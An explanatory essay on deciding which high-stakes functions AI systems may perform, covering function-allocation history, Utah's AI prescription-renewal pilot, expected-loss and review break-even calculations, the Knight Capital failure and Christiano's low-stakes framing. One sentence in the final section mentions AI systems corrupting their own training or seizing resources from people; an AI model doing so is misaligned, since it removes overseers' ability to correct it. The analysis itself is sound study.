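# Deciding which high-stakes functions AI systems may safely perform

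## Background: functions, failures and the decision to delegate

Organisations increasingly hand AI systems work in which a mistake can injure someone, lose a great deal of money or damage an institution. Somebody first has to judge how often the system will go wrong, what its mistakes would do, and whether anyone could catch or reverse them in time. Psychologists and engineers have argued since the mid-twentieth century about which parts of a job to give to a machine, a problem they call function allocation. Many of their early cases came from aviation and nuclear power. Large language models have reopened the argument, because a single model can attempt almost any task someone can describe in words.

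### One model, three functions

Suppose one model does three jobs. It drafts replies to customers' emails, and an employee reads each draft before sending it. It renews prescriptions for people with long-term illnesses. It also shuts a steam valve at a nuclear power plant when the instruments indicate a leak.

A bad draft wastes a minute of the employee's time. A wrong renewal can leave a patient on a drug that no longer suits them, and weeks may pass before anyone notices. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a literature review by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes an accident in which the valve matters. A tube bursts inside a steam generator, and the reactor normally shuts itself down. The operator then works quickly through a written procedure to isolate the damaged generator, which involves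 cutting off its main feedwater, closing the main steam isolation valve and sending auxiliary feedwater to the other generators. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that automation could take over such steps while the operator attends to harder decisions. A system that closed the wrong valve would make the accident worse.

The model has the same abilities in all three jobs, so testing the model alone cannot show which of them it should be given. Permission should therefore be decided separately for each function.

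In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced the first state-approved programme in the United States to let an AI system legally take part in prescription renewal decisions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). Doctronic, a health company, supplies the system. Its pilot is a convenient example for defining terms.

### Functions, failures and the meaning of "safe"

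A *function* is a defined job within a larger activity, with stated inputs, outputs and powers to act. "Practising medicine" is too broad to count as one. Utah's AI system has a much narrower job, which is to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (JAMA Health Forum, 2026). *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that the system checks the patient's identity and looks for contraindications (reasons why the drug might harm this patient). The programme excludes high-risk medications and refers uncertain cases to a clinician.

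The powers a system is given matter as much as the task it performs. Under the pilot's terms, physicians review the system's output for the first 250 patients. Recommending a renewal to a doctor and issuing one without a doctor are different functions, even if the model reads the same information and reaches the same answer in both cases.

A *configured system* is a model together with the prompts, tools, permissions, safeguards and setting in which people use it. Changing anything other than the model can still change how often the system fails. For example, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy supervises the pilot, and its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considers whether the pilot should depend on access to the health record kept by a patient's usual in-person provider. A system that can read that record and one that relies on other information are different configured systems,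 so evidence about one applies only partly to the other.

A *failure* is an output or action that does not meet the function's stated requirement, whether or not anyone is hurt. *Harm* is the damage that follows when nobody stops a failure in time, and *severity* is how bad that damage is. The early Utah figures show why these need separate words. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that over the pilot's first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The physicians therefore disagreed with six or seven renewal recommendations for every hundred requests.

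Whether those six or seven cases are failures depends on the requirement. If the system must decide as the reviewing doctor would, all of them are. If it must never renew a drug that the patient should not be taking, some may only be differences in caution, and a few of the renewals that the doctors approved may also be failures. The figures don't measure harm, because a doctor reviewed the recommendations before they reached patients. They are also weak evidence, because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

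*Reliability* is how rarely a system fails at a function over many uses in real conditions. A reliability figure means little unless we know the function. A system that fails once in a thousand uses will fail about a thousand times in a million, which is a nuisance if it drafts emails clumsily but could put people in hospital if it gets renewals wrong. The plant may need its valve in an emergency only once in several decades, so nobody will ever observe a failure rate over a million real uses.

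Calling a system safe for a function means that its remaining failures are acceptable by some stated criterion. It cannot sensibly mean that the system never fails, because every person and machine eventually does. The criterion might be a ceiling on the rate of wrong prescription renewals, or a requirement to do no worse than the doctors who would otherwise handle the renewals. People who use different criteria can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is safe. Utah's announcement lists measures that the pilot tracks, including safety outcomes, timeliness of refills, patients' access and satisfaction, and cost. It does not give the level of any of these at which the state would judge the system unsafe, so the list is not yet a criterion.

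### Who decides

Several parties set criteria, and their criteria sometimes differ. The developer decides first, when it chooses which cases its system will accept and which it will pass on. The organisation that deploys the system then makes its own decision, since it controls the setting and the staff. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the state's experiment had grown to include pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

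Regulators can forbid a function, permit it, or permit it on conditions. State and federal law do not, on their face, let AI programs handle prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Utah had waived its requirements and that the federal Food and Drug Administration had signalled that it did not plan to intervene. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* explains that the state will not enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company Doctronic as long as it keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections. In nuclear power, the regulator's reviewers examine how an applicant for a plant licence has divided tasks between operators and machines. Insurers can also refuse to cover a function or charge so much for coverage that nobody performs it.

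These parties can disagree. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Utah's medical board wants the Doctronic pilot halted. Another part of the state government had launched the pilot six months earlier.

### Dividing work by who does it better

For most of its history, the study of function allocation started from a simpler idea, which was to find out what people and machines each do well and divide the work to match. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) is the classic statement of this approach. The psychologist Paul Fitts edited the report and wrote it with nine colleagues for the US Air Navigation Development Board. They judged that people were better than the machines of the day at six things: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing much information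 for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from particular cases to a general principle), and exercising judgement. They judged that machines were better at five: responding fast and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

The report is more cautious about this "Fitts list" than later engineers, who often read it as a rule for assigning jobs. It warns that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do, and it classes some of its own statements as little better than informed opinion. The group argued that people who watch an automatic system for long periods grow bored, and that someone who has not been following the traffic cannot take over sensibly in an emergency. They concluded that machines should in general monitor people. For instance,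 equipment should make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space.

Critics have long objected that Fitts's list treats people and machines as interchangeable, when automating part of a job usually changes the rest. Fitts conceded in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list at all.

Researchers in a second tradition study how much of a function to automate. Their standard tool is a ten-point scale of *levels of automation*, best known from a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ in what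 it tells people afterwards; at level 10 it ignores them altogether. The paper also applies the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, so a system might be highly automated for reading medical records but not for making decisions. The first phase of the Utah pilot, with doctors checking the output, is probably closest to level 5.

The scale gives designers a common language, but it is easy to misuse. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, told a workshop that her students take the numbers literally and set out to build "a level five" (National Academies, *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?*, 2018). She pointed out that a single drone mission involves several levels at once.

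Dickerson and colleagues screened 8,729 publications and found 123 that met their criteria. These overwhelmingly recommended the middle levels, 5 and 6, partly to keep operators alert and in practice. Nearly all the papers on keeping people involved argued that only a human should decide where risk is high.

### Skill, rule, knowledge and expertise

Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, offered engineers a different framework, which began with three kinds of behaviour that the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen had distinguished. Skill-based behaviour is practised and nearly automatic, like holding an aircraft on its heading and altitude. Rule-based behaviour follows a procedure, as when an engine light comes on and the pilot finds the right page of the manual. Knowledge-based behaviour relies on a mental model of the situation, and her example is the captain who chose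 in 2009 to land a crippled airliner on the Hudson River. Cummings added expertise, which people gain only by using their knowledge under widely varying conditions. A pilot who has handled many system failures has more expertise than one who has flown the same hours without incident.

She then related skills, rules, knowledge and expertise to uncertainty, which rises as information becomes scarce or unreliable. Skills are the best candidates for automation, provided that sensors are accurate. People struggle to concentrate for more than 20 to 30 minutes and take about half a second to react, while an autopilot has neither weakness. Rules are possible candidates if the rule set is well established and tested. She would let computers organise and filter information for knowledge-based work, but leave expertise to people, with the computer as an aid. The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 shows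 why sensor accuracy matters. Ice caused the airspeed instruments to give false readings, and the crew could not cope with the confusion that followed.

Of the three functions from the start of this section, those that her map ranks as better suited to automation are also those whose failure could do more harm. Shutting the valve is a promising candidate because it means following rules with good instruments. Renewing a prescription also follows rules, but with more uncertainty about the patient. Answering an angry customer takes tact and judgement, which puts it among the work to leave to people.

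Neither ranking is wrong, and reactors are in fact highly automated, for the reasons Cummings gives. But a ranking by capability cannot settle which functions a system should be permitted to perform, because it leaves out the harm an error would do. Fitts's group did make safety the first requirement of air traffic control, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens included the risk attached to a decision among their secondary criteria. Their schemes, however, provide no way to weigh that risk, such as a way to decide how much more evidence a renewal needs than an email, or whether rare disasters should count for more than frequent annoyances. The usual first step is to multiply the probability of each failure by the harm it would do. According to *Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, the field traditionally begins by asking whether full automation is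 mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable, but a function that can be fully automated may still be a bad one to hand over.

Showing that a machine does a task better than a person also does not establish that it does the task well enough. Where mistakes do little harm, a machine that is slightly worse than a person may be acceptable.

### What recent AI has changed

Several of the old claims about what machines cannot do no longer hold. Fitts's group wrote that nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, and they assigned judgement and improvisation to people for similar reasons. In 2014 Cummings wrote that true expertise was beyond computers "for now" and that computer vision was far behind human sight. Her examples included an algorithm that recognised cats with 15.8% accuracy, which was a breakthrough at the time. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial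 Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) still argued that machine learning could not use expectation to fill gaps in what it perceives, as a driver does on seeing a stop sign half hidden by leaves. She expected that, for the foreseeable future, systems would remain unable to improvise alternative plans in ambiguous traffic.

Current models do all of these things, often well. Dickerson and colleagues accept that AI sometimes matches or beats people at tasks once thought uniquely human. Yet they attribute the literature's preference for human decision-makers to machines' lack of judgement and expertise, and most of the papers they reviewed predate today's models. The preference may still be right, but it needs a better reason.

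The meaning of "automation" has also changed. In 1951, and mostly still in 2014, automating a rule meant programming a machine to apply it the same way every time. A language model given the same rule as text will usually follow it, but its behaviour comes from training and can vary with the wording of a request. It was fairly safe to assume that an autopilot would do rule-based work reliably, but that assumption now needs testing for each configured system. Other parts of the older work remain more relevant, especially the warnings that sensors fail and that people are poor monitors.

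Since inability no longer rules out so many functions in advance, more of the decision rests on consequences and evidence. Anyone who has to make it faces these questions:

1. What would a failure cost, whom would it hurt, and could anyone undo it?
2. Does average performance over many uses settle the matter, or could a single error be catastrophic?
3. What evidence and oversight do standards and laws demand for a function with those consequences?
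4. Does the system have the abilities that the function requires, including the ability to recognise a case beyond them?
5. How often does it fail, and how much testing would it take to know?
6. Where, when and on which cases may it act?
7. Would a person's approval really catch its mistakes?
8. How do its failures compare with those of the people or processes it would replace, and what harm comes from keeping it out?
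9. Are there functions that AI should not have however well it performs?

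## What an error costs, and when that cost permits delegation

How reliable a system must be depends on what its failures would do. A *failure-cost assessment* works this out for one function. The assessor lists the ways the function can fail, identifies who each failure would affect, and judges how bad the damage would be and whether anyone could catch or undo it. Weighting the damage by the rough probability of each failure gives an expected loss, which the assessor can compare with what delegation saves and what checking the system's work costs.

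### Listing the failures

The list starts from the function's stated requirement and includes omissions as well as wrong actions. In medicine, omissions seem to account for most of the danger. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advice on 100 real questions from doctors to specialists. A panel of 29 physicians rated how much good or harm each of 4,249 possible actions would do. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, and over 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Advice to do nothing at all would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. *IatroBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, also found more harm from omission than from wrong action.

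The assessor of a prescription-renewal system needs to list refusing a valid renewal as an error, as well as granting a bad one. If the assessor counted only bad renewals, a system that refused every request would look perfect.

Test results can suggest further entries. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, partly on simulated customer-service work, where the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund. A rarer failure, such as exposing a customer's data, can cost far more.

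### Judging what each failure would do

Severity is only part of what a failure costs. The assessor also needs its reach (how many people it affects), its duration, its reversibility, and the chance that someone notices in time. Here is how three failures of the renewal function might look, using illustrative judgements:

| Failure | Severity | Reach and duration | Can anyone undo it? | Would anyone notice in time? |
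|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renews a drug that no longer suits the patient | Mild to severe | One patient, perhaps for months | Easily before the patient takes it, perhaps not afterwards | Perhaps at the next appointment |
| Refuses a valid renewal | Usually mild, severe for some drugs | One patient, for days | Usually, if a clinician renews it promptly | Probably, because the patient will complain |
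| Stops checking for one drug interaction after a software update | Moderate to severe | Every patient on both drugs, until someone repairs it | Only for patients who have not yet taken the drugs | Unlikely from any single case |

An error's reach deserves separate attention because a software fault that misses a drug interaction can repeat in every case the system handles, whereas a doctor who forgets one endangers only her own patients.

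Reversibility depends heavily on the powers a system has. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) classes drafting an email as reversible, and sending it, deleting a database or executing a trade as irreversible. A model that writes emails therefore moves from one class to the other when it gains permission to send them. Reversibility also has degrees. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, sorts actions into four classes: those with no outside effect, those that software can reverse automatically, those that take effort or compensation to reverse, and those that nobody can reverse. Many trades probably belong in the third class, because a firm can sell shares it bought by mistake, but only at the price the market then offers. An action can also become harder to reverse over time. A pharmacist can cancel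 a bad renewal the same afternoon, but six weeks later the patient has already taken the tablets.

People can't undo a failure until they notice it, so *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) judges the consequence of a wrong decision by its severity, its probability, and how easily someone could detect the error before it does harm. Assessors should estimate detectability separately for each failure, because some produce an error message and others look like success. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six language models on 24 multi-step tasks, with and without a fault injected into one tool call. The models treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of runs, but a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%, in only 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs without an injected fault, partly because the test environments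 produce some errors of their own. Telling the models to check each result made no measurable difference. These models are well behind today's best, so current rates probably differ, but people also find plausible wrong values hard to catch.

Srivastava would have the assessor record all of this in a *Consequence Register*, which sorts harms into twelve categories: injury, psychological harm, discrimination, loss of privacy, loss of dignity or autonomy, security breaches, financial loss, legal trouble, interrupted operations, reputational damage, environmental damage, and damage to society or its institutions. Each entry describes a scenario, the people it affects, the harm's severity, reach, duration and reversibility, and how much harm, if any, the organisation will tolerate. An entry counts as high-consequence if the harm is severe or irreversible, and it keeps that label however good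 the safeguards are. This is sensible because a safeguard can break or somebody can switch it off.

Such ratings still rest on judgement. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates failures by similar criteria (scope, reversibility, the system's autonomy, and how easily the failure can be detected before it causes harm) and describes its ratings as illustrative and unvalidated.

### From a list to an expected loss

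Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a formula for the expected loss from one use of a system, such as one renewal or one loan decision. It uses these symbols:

- F means that the system fails.
- H means that harm occurs.
- S is the severity of the harm, in dollars or another unit.
- A is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. Higher values mean that people have less say, less ability to override the system, or slower warning of a failure.
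- P(F) is the probability of a failure.
- P(H|F,A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at that level of automation.
- E[S|H] is the average severity of the harms that occur.

The derivation takes two steps. Every use either ends in harm or doesn't, so the average loss is

E[loss] = P(H) × E[loss|H] + P(no H) × E[loss|no H].

A use without harm costs nothing, so the second term is zero and the expected loss is P(H) × E[S|H]. Harm, in turn, can come about with a failure or without one:

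P(H) = P(F) × P(H|F,A) + P(no F) × P(H|no F,A).

Srivastava and Sah assume that harm never occurs without a failure. This removes the last term and leaves

**expected loss = P(F) × P(H|F,A) × E[S|H].**

They also assume that the level of automation does not affect how often the system fails, so an organisation can change the amount of oversight without re-estimating P(F). They concede that this assumption may not hold, for instance if firms test their most automated systems more thoroughly.

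The paper's example is an invented lender that processes 1,000 applications a month. Its system fails on 3% of them, and the average harm costs $50,000. With almost no oversight, 85% of failures lead to harm, so the expected loss per application is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275. If human reviewers cut the share of failures that lead to harm to 15%, the expected loss falls to $225. The lender avoids $1.05 million a month in expected losses and pays $100,000 for the reviewers. To get the same reduction from a better model instead, it would have to cut the failure rate from 3% to about 0.5%.

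The example shows that oversight and accuracy can partly substitute for each other. But it probably overstates the loss, because it counts every failure that takes effect as harmful. Many data errors would leave a loan decision unchanged or move it only slightly, and a real lender would need to find out how many.

### Knight Capital and the danger of one event

Srivastava and Sah apply the formula to Knight Capital, an American stockbroker that lost $440 million, by their figure, in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, puts the loss at more than $460 million. The trading software used no machine learning, but the case shows how an automated system can turn a small mistake into a huge loss.

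Knight Capital stopped using a feature of its order-routing software in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that stopped this feature from sending more orders once a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the feature. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on only seven of the eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old feature. When trading opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the setting switched on the old feature on the eighth. That server kept sending orders, making 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

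According to the SEC, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails identifying the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and this activated the old feature on those as well. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

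Srivastava and Sah apply their formula to the episode as $440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million, where $500 million is their estimate of Knight's maximum exposure. This gives P(F) ≈ 0.98, and they conclude that Knight's deployment process was almost certain to fail.

The calculation doesn't support that conclusion. Expected loss is an average over many deployments, but $440 million is the loss from one. By the same method, a lottery winner could divide her winnings by the jackpot and conclude that every ticket wins. The other inputs are also doubtful. Srivastava and Sah use 0.9, their rating of Knight's level of automation, as a probability of harm, and they use a maximum exposure where the equation needs an average severity. Putting the SEC's $460 million into the same equation gives a P(F) of 1.02, which is impossible for a probability.

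One failure shows little about P(F) except that it is above zero. Estimating it requires knowing how many comparable deployments there were and how many of them failed. If one deployment in a thousand failed this way, the expected loss would be about $460,000 per deployment. Srivastava and Sah also calculate that closer oversight would have cut the expected loss to $74 million, and better testing to $45 million. Both figures start from the 0.98 and add assumed improvements, so they cannot show which remedy was more worth paying for.

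Knight could have made a better decision without a good estimate of P(F). The SEC found that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have averted the disaster. If a second technician cost $200 per deployment and caught 80% of such mistakes, then with $460 million at stake, the check would pay for itself whenever the chance of a disaster exceeded about one in 1.8 million. This calculation does require knowing how much Knight could lose. When the SEC announced Knight's $12 million penalty, one of its enforcement chiefs said that brokers must ask of each component "what would happen if the component malfunctions" (SEC, 2013).

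The case also shows a gap in the formula, which holds severity constant across levels of automation even though oversight can change it. Srivastava and Sah treat a rapid shutdown as lowering the *probability* of harm. But a shutdown after five minutes would still have left Knight with a loss, though a much smaller one, perhaps $50 million if the loss had built up evenly.

### Harm without failure

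Srivastava's R-BED, published in November 2026, relaxes both assumptions. It lets A stand for the whole configured system and makes every factor depend on it:

E[loss from failures|A] = P(F|A) × P(H|F,A) × E[S|H,F,A].

The failure rate and the severity of harm no longer have to stay the same when the configuration changes. In an invented example in R-BED, a system fails in 4% of sessions, 80% of its failures cause harm, and the average harm is 60 units, so the expected loss is 1.92 units per session. A new safeguard cuts the share of failures that cause harm to 1%. The average harm rises to 70 units because the harms that still get through are the larger ones, but the expected loss falls to 0.028 units per session. This flexibility requires the organisation to gather new evidence whenever the configuration changes.

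R-BED also covers harm that occurs without any failure, using two separate calculations. The first is for harm from a system that works exactly as intended, such as when a renewal system follows its approved guidelines perfectly but the guidelines are out of date. The expected loss is the probability of such harm multiplied by its average severity, and no accuracy test will reveal it. The second is for misuse, such as using a stolen identity to obtain drugs. The expected loss is the probability of an attempt, times the probability that it succeeds against the safeguards, times the average severity of the harm when an attempt succeeds. These probabilities are hard to estimate because people change their behaviour once they learn what a system allows.

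A study of AI in computing jobs found that risks such as hallucination (confident false statements) may decline as models improve, but malicious use and security risks may persist or increase, according to a summary by IGPA, a public-policy institute at the University of Illinois.

Neither framework has been shown to improve decisions. Srivastava and Sah leave empirical validation to future work. R-BED sets out seven hypotheses, including that trained reviewers would agree on how to classify the same system, and none has been tested. The formulas are correct under their assumptions, but each number entered into them is only as reliable as the evidence for it.

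### When review pays, and when delegation does

Suppose a system fails in 1% of uses and 20% of its failures cause harm, so one use in 500 ends in harm. A person could review each output for $2 and would stop 80% of the harmful failures, preventing one harm in every 625 uses. Those 625 reviews would cost $1,250, so review saves money if the average harm costs more than that.

In general, the break-even severity is the cost of a review divided by (share of harmful failures stopped × P(F) × P(H|F)). Changing one number at a time gives:

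| Change | Break-even severity |
|---|---|
| None | $1,250 |
| The system fails in 5% of uses | $250 |
| The system fails in 0.1% of uses | $12,500 |
| Half of failures cause harm | $500 |
| 5% of failures cause harm | $5,000 |
| A review costs 50 cents | $312.50 |
| A review costs $10 | $6,250 |
| Review stops 95% of harmful failures | $1,053 |
| Review stops 40% of harmful failures | $2,500 |

As a system improves, each review prevents less harm, so organisations will have good reason to drop review from functions that once needed it. The 80% is probably the least reliable figure, since busy reviewers may approve almost everything they see.

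The $2 should include more than the reviewer's time. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) adds the cost of redoing a task whenever a check finds an error. If reviewers catch 80% of all failures and each repeat costs $30, redoing tasks adds 24 cents per use and raises the break-even severity to $1,400. False alarms can cost more. If reviewers also send back 5% of the good outputs, the break-even severity rises to about $2,330.

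The organisation must also decide whether to delegate at all. Suppose that using the system saves $6 each time compared with paying a person, and, for simplicity, that the person would never cause harm. If the organisation pays $2 to review each use, it still saves $4 per use, and one use in 2,500 ends in harm, so delegation with review is worthwhile until the average harm costs $10,000. On these numbers, the best policy is to delegate without review when the average harm costs less than $1,250, delegate with review when it costs between $1,250 and $10,000, and keep the function with people when it costs more. The $10,000 limit is too low, because people make harmful mistakes too. An organisation that can tell risky cases from routine ones may do better by reviewing only the risky ones.

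Reversibility matters because undoing an error can reduce its severity. Suppose an error does $5,000 of damage if nobody notices it, but only $50 if somebody undoes it in time. If people notice 90% of these errors in time, the average harm is $545, and reviewing every output costs more than it saves. If they notice only half, the average harm is $2,525, and review saves money. Review becomes worthwhile when the chance of noticing an error in time falls below about 76%. A reliable alarm and a quick way to undo mistakes can therefore replace much advance checking, but only for actions that can be undone.

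### Harms without an obvious price

The break-even rule needs severity in dollars, but many harms have no price, so a common response is to grade them. Wu and colleagues used the World Health Organization's definitions of harm severity and gave worse errors more weight. Rabanser and colleagues weight minor breaches at 0.25, medium ones at 0.5 and serious ones at 1, then multiply the average weight by the probability of a breach. Under these weights, an agent that commits minor breaches in 4% of tasks gets the same safety score as one that commits serious breaches in 1%. Some organisations would strongly prefer one of these agents to the other, and more testing can't settle which preference is right, because the weights are a value judgement.

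Srivastava uses R-BED to estimate the probability that a non-financial harm reaches a stated level, and refuses to convert such harms into money. The organisation compares that probability with a limit it has chosen. Suppose the renewal system fails in 1% of cases, 20% of its failures cause harm, and 2% of those harms put the patient in hospital. There would then be 40 hospital admissions per million renewals, and a regulator could decide whether that is tolerable without putting a monetary value on them. R-BED also lets an organisation prohibit a harm outright, whatever the saving.

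An economist would object that the trade-off remains even when people refuse to name a price. At $2 each, reviewing a million renewals costs $2 million. If the reviews prevent 32 of the 40 admissions, that is $62,500 per admission prevented. A regulator who decides against review is in effect deciding that preventing an admission isn't worth $62,500, and it seems better to know this. The objection is weaker when one party saves the money and another suffers the harm, or when no payment could restore what the victim lost, as with a wrongful arrest.

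### Averages that depend on rare extremes

An average severity can also mislead when a few harms account for most of the loss. Suppose that in the break-even example, 99 of every 100 harms cost $250 each and the other costs $100,000. The average is just under $1,250, but one harm in a hundred accounts for 80% of the total.

A pilot would probably miss this. In 5,000 uses the system would cause about ten harms, and there is a 90% chance that none of them would be the expensive kind. In that case the organisation would put the average cost at $250 and conclude that review was not worth the money. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that in medicine, expert review of a sample of cases cannot systematically find rare but severe failures. Knight's record was misleading in the same way. The SEC found that in October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data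 after the market opened. The loss ten months later was about sixty times as large.

The type of failure that reviewers catch matters too. Suppose they stop 80% of harmful failures, but only cheap ones. For every hundred harms, the organisation would spend $100,000 on review and prevent $20,000 of damage. The break-even rule therefore works only if review stops expensive failures at least as often as cheap ones.

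Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because good behaviour in 99% of tasks could hide a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Srivastava asks organisations to estimate a *stressed loss* as well as an expected loss. The organisation describes a severe but plausible event, such as a faulty update that affects every customer at once, and works out whether it could withstand the result, without needing to know how likely the event is. If the loss would ruin the organisation, comparing average losses is the wrong test.

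### Who bears the loss

A calculation of an error's severity can be correct for the organisation that makes it but wrong once harm to other people is counted. The $50,000 severity in Srivastava and Sah's loan example consists of regulatory fines, legal costs and damage to the lender's reputation. It leaves out harm to applicants whom the system wrongly refuses, who may lose a house or pay a higher rate elsewhere. Kandikatla and Radeljić rate the consequences of a wrong loan decision as high, but the harms they list are also mostly the bank's: financial losses, penalties, a damaged reputation and breaches of fair-lending rules.

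An assessment should record losses separately for each group before adding them up, because a total can hide some of them. Knight's trades moved share prices, and the SEC found that some other investors got worse prices as a result while others got better ones. These gains and losses partly cancel out in a total, even though the investors who lost money received nothing from those who gained.

How the cost of an error is divided can decide whether anyone checks the system's work. Suppose an average harm costs $2,000, of which the company that runs the system pays $400 and its customers bear the rest. If review breaks even at an average harm of $1,250, it is worthwhile for the company and its customers taken together, but the company, counting only its own $400, would not pay for it. If a law made the company compensate its customers in full, the company would pay for review, even though the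 system and its failure rate stayed the same.

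## Low-stakes and catastrophic settings

Expected loss is a good guide when an AI system drafts emails, because no single bad draft matters much, but a poor one when it shuts a reactor's steam valve, because one wrong closure could be the worst event in the plant's history. Work in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, defines this difference precisely.

### What makes a setting low-stakes

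In 2021 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, called a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions in it. They care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Christiano wanted to give researchers a simpler problem to study, but his definition also helps to sort the functions people might delegate to AI. Whether a function is low-stakes depends more on the world than on the AI. Drafting emails is low-stakes because a single email can do little harm, however good or bad the model is.

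His formal version uses three quantities:

- T is the number of decisions the system makes.
- ρ (rho) is the most that any one decision can change the outcome, if all later decisions are good ones.
- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. Developers can train the system on everything up to one decision before it has to make the decision k steps later.

The goal is a total outcome within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would achieve, meaning a model of similar ability that decides as people would want. O(…) stands for "at most some constant times". Ignoring the constant and dividing by T gives an average shortfall of ρk/√T per decision. With ρ = 1 and k = 1,000:

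| Decisions | Total shortfall allowed | Average per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 1 |
| 100 million | 10 million | 0.1 |
| 10 billion | 100 million | 0.01 |

An average shortfall of 1 is the worst possible result here, so the bound rules nothing out until the system has made more than k² decisions, in this case a million. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a day, with daily retraining, would need nearly three years to reach a million and 274 years to reach a hundred million. The bound is not a forecast, because it covers the worst case and real systems may learn much faster. It is more useful for showing how much k matters. If k falls from 1,000 to 10, the average shortfall reaches 0.1 after 10,000 decisions instead of a hundred million.

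The bound becomes useless when ρ is enormous. Suppose an ordinary decision is worth 1 unit but the worst single error loses a billion. Over a hundred million decisions, the work is worth 100 million units, and the allowed shortfall is a billion × 1,000 × 10,000, or 10¹⁶. The bound therefore allows ten million of the worst errors, even though just one would lose ten times the value of all the work. Christiano therefore treats the bound as meaningful only when ρk, the damage that AI systems can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

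### Why averages can be enough

Christiano's argument begins by splitting the total shortfall into single decisions. Let U_t(y) be the expected outcome if the system outputs y at decision t and an aligned model makes every later decision. Let y_t be the system's actual output and y*_t the aligned one. Making the actual choice at t and aligned choices from then on is the same course of events whether one counts from t or from t + 1, so U_t(y_t) = U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}). When one adds up the gaps between aligned and actual choices, the middle terms cancel:

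U_1(y*_1) − U_T(y_T) = sum over all t of [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)].

The left side is the total shortfall, and no gap on the right can exceed ρ. Training on the decisions the system actually faces shrinks the gaps. For convex problems, a mathematically well-behaved class, the standard training method provably keeps the sum of the gaps from growing faster than √T. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the bound there depends on a less formal argument that where training falls short of the best possible model, it probably holds back aligned and unaligned models alike.

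If this works, developers don't have to foresee every strange case. When conditions change, the system does badly for a while, they retrain it, and the cost of the bad patch is small. For a real function, the argument depends on four premises:

1. No single error can do more than limited harm.
2. People notice the errors.
3. Corrections arrive before the errors add up to something serious.
4. Errors don't strike together.

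### How much one error can do

The limit on harm depends mostly on the system's powers. Christiano's definition also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, since either would prevent further correction.

Whether a setting is catastrophic also depends on whose harm counts. A bad prescription renewal might kill a patient, which is a total loss for that patient but a small one relative to a national programme. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a car crash. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb and colleagues, 2014) is concerned with harm to society as a whole and sets aside harm to single individuals. Prescription renewal is a catastrophic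 setting in the first sense whenever a drug can kill, but in the second it is low-stakes until an error can reach a large part of the population. A regulator could defend either definition but should state which it uses, because they require very different evidence.

### Errors that nobody notices

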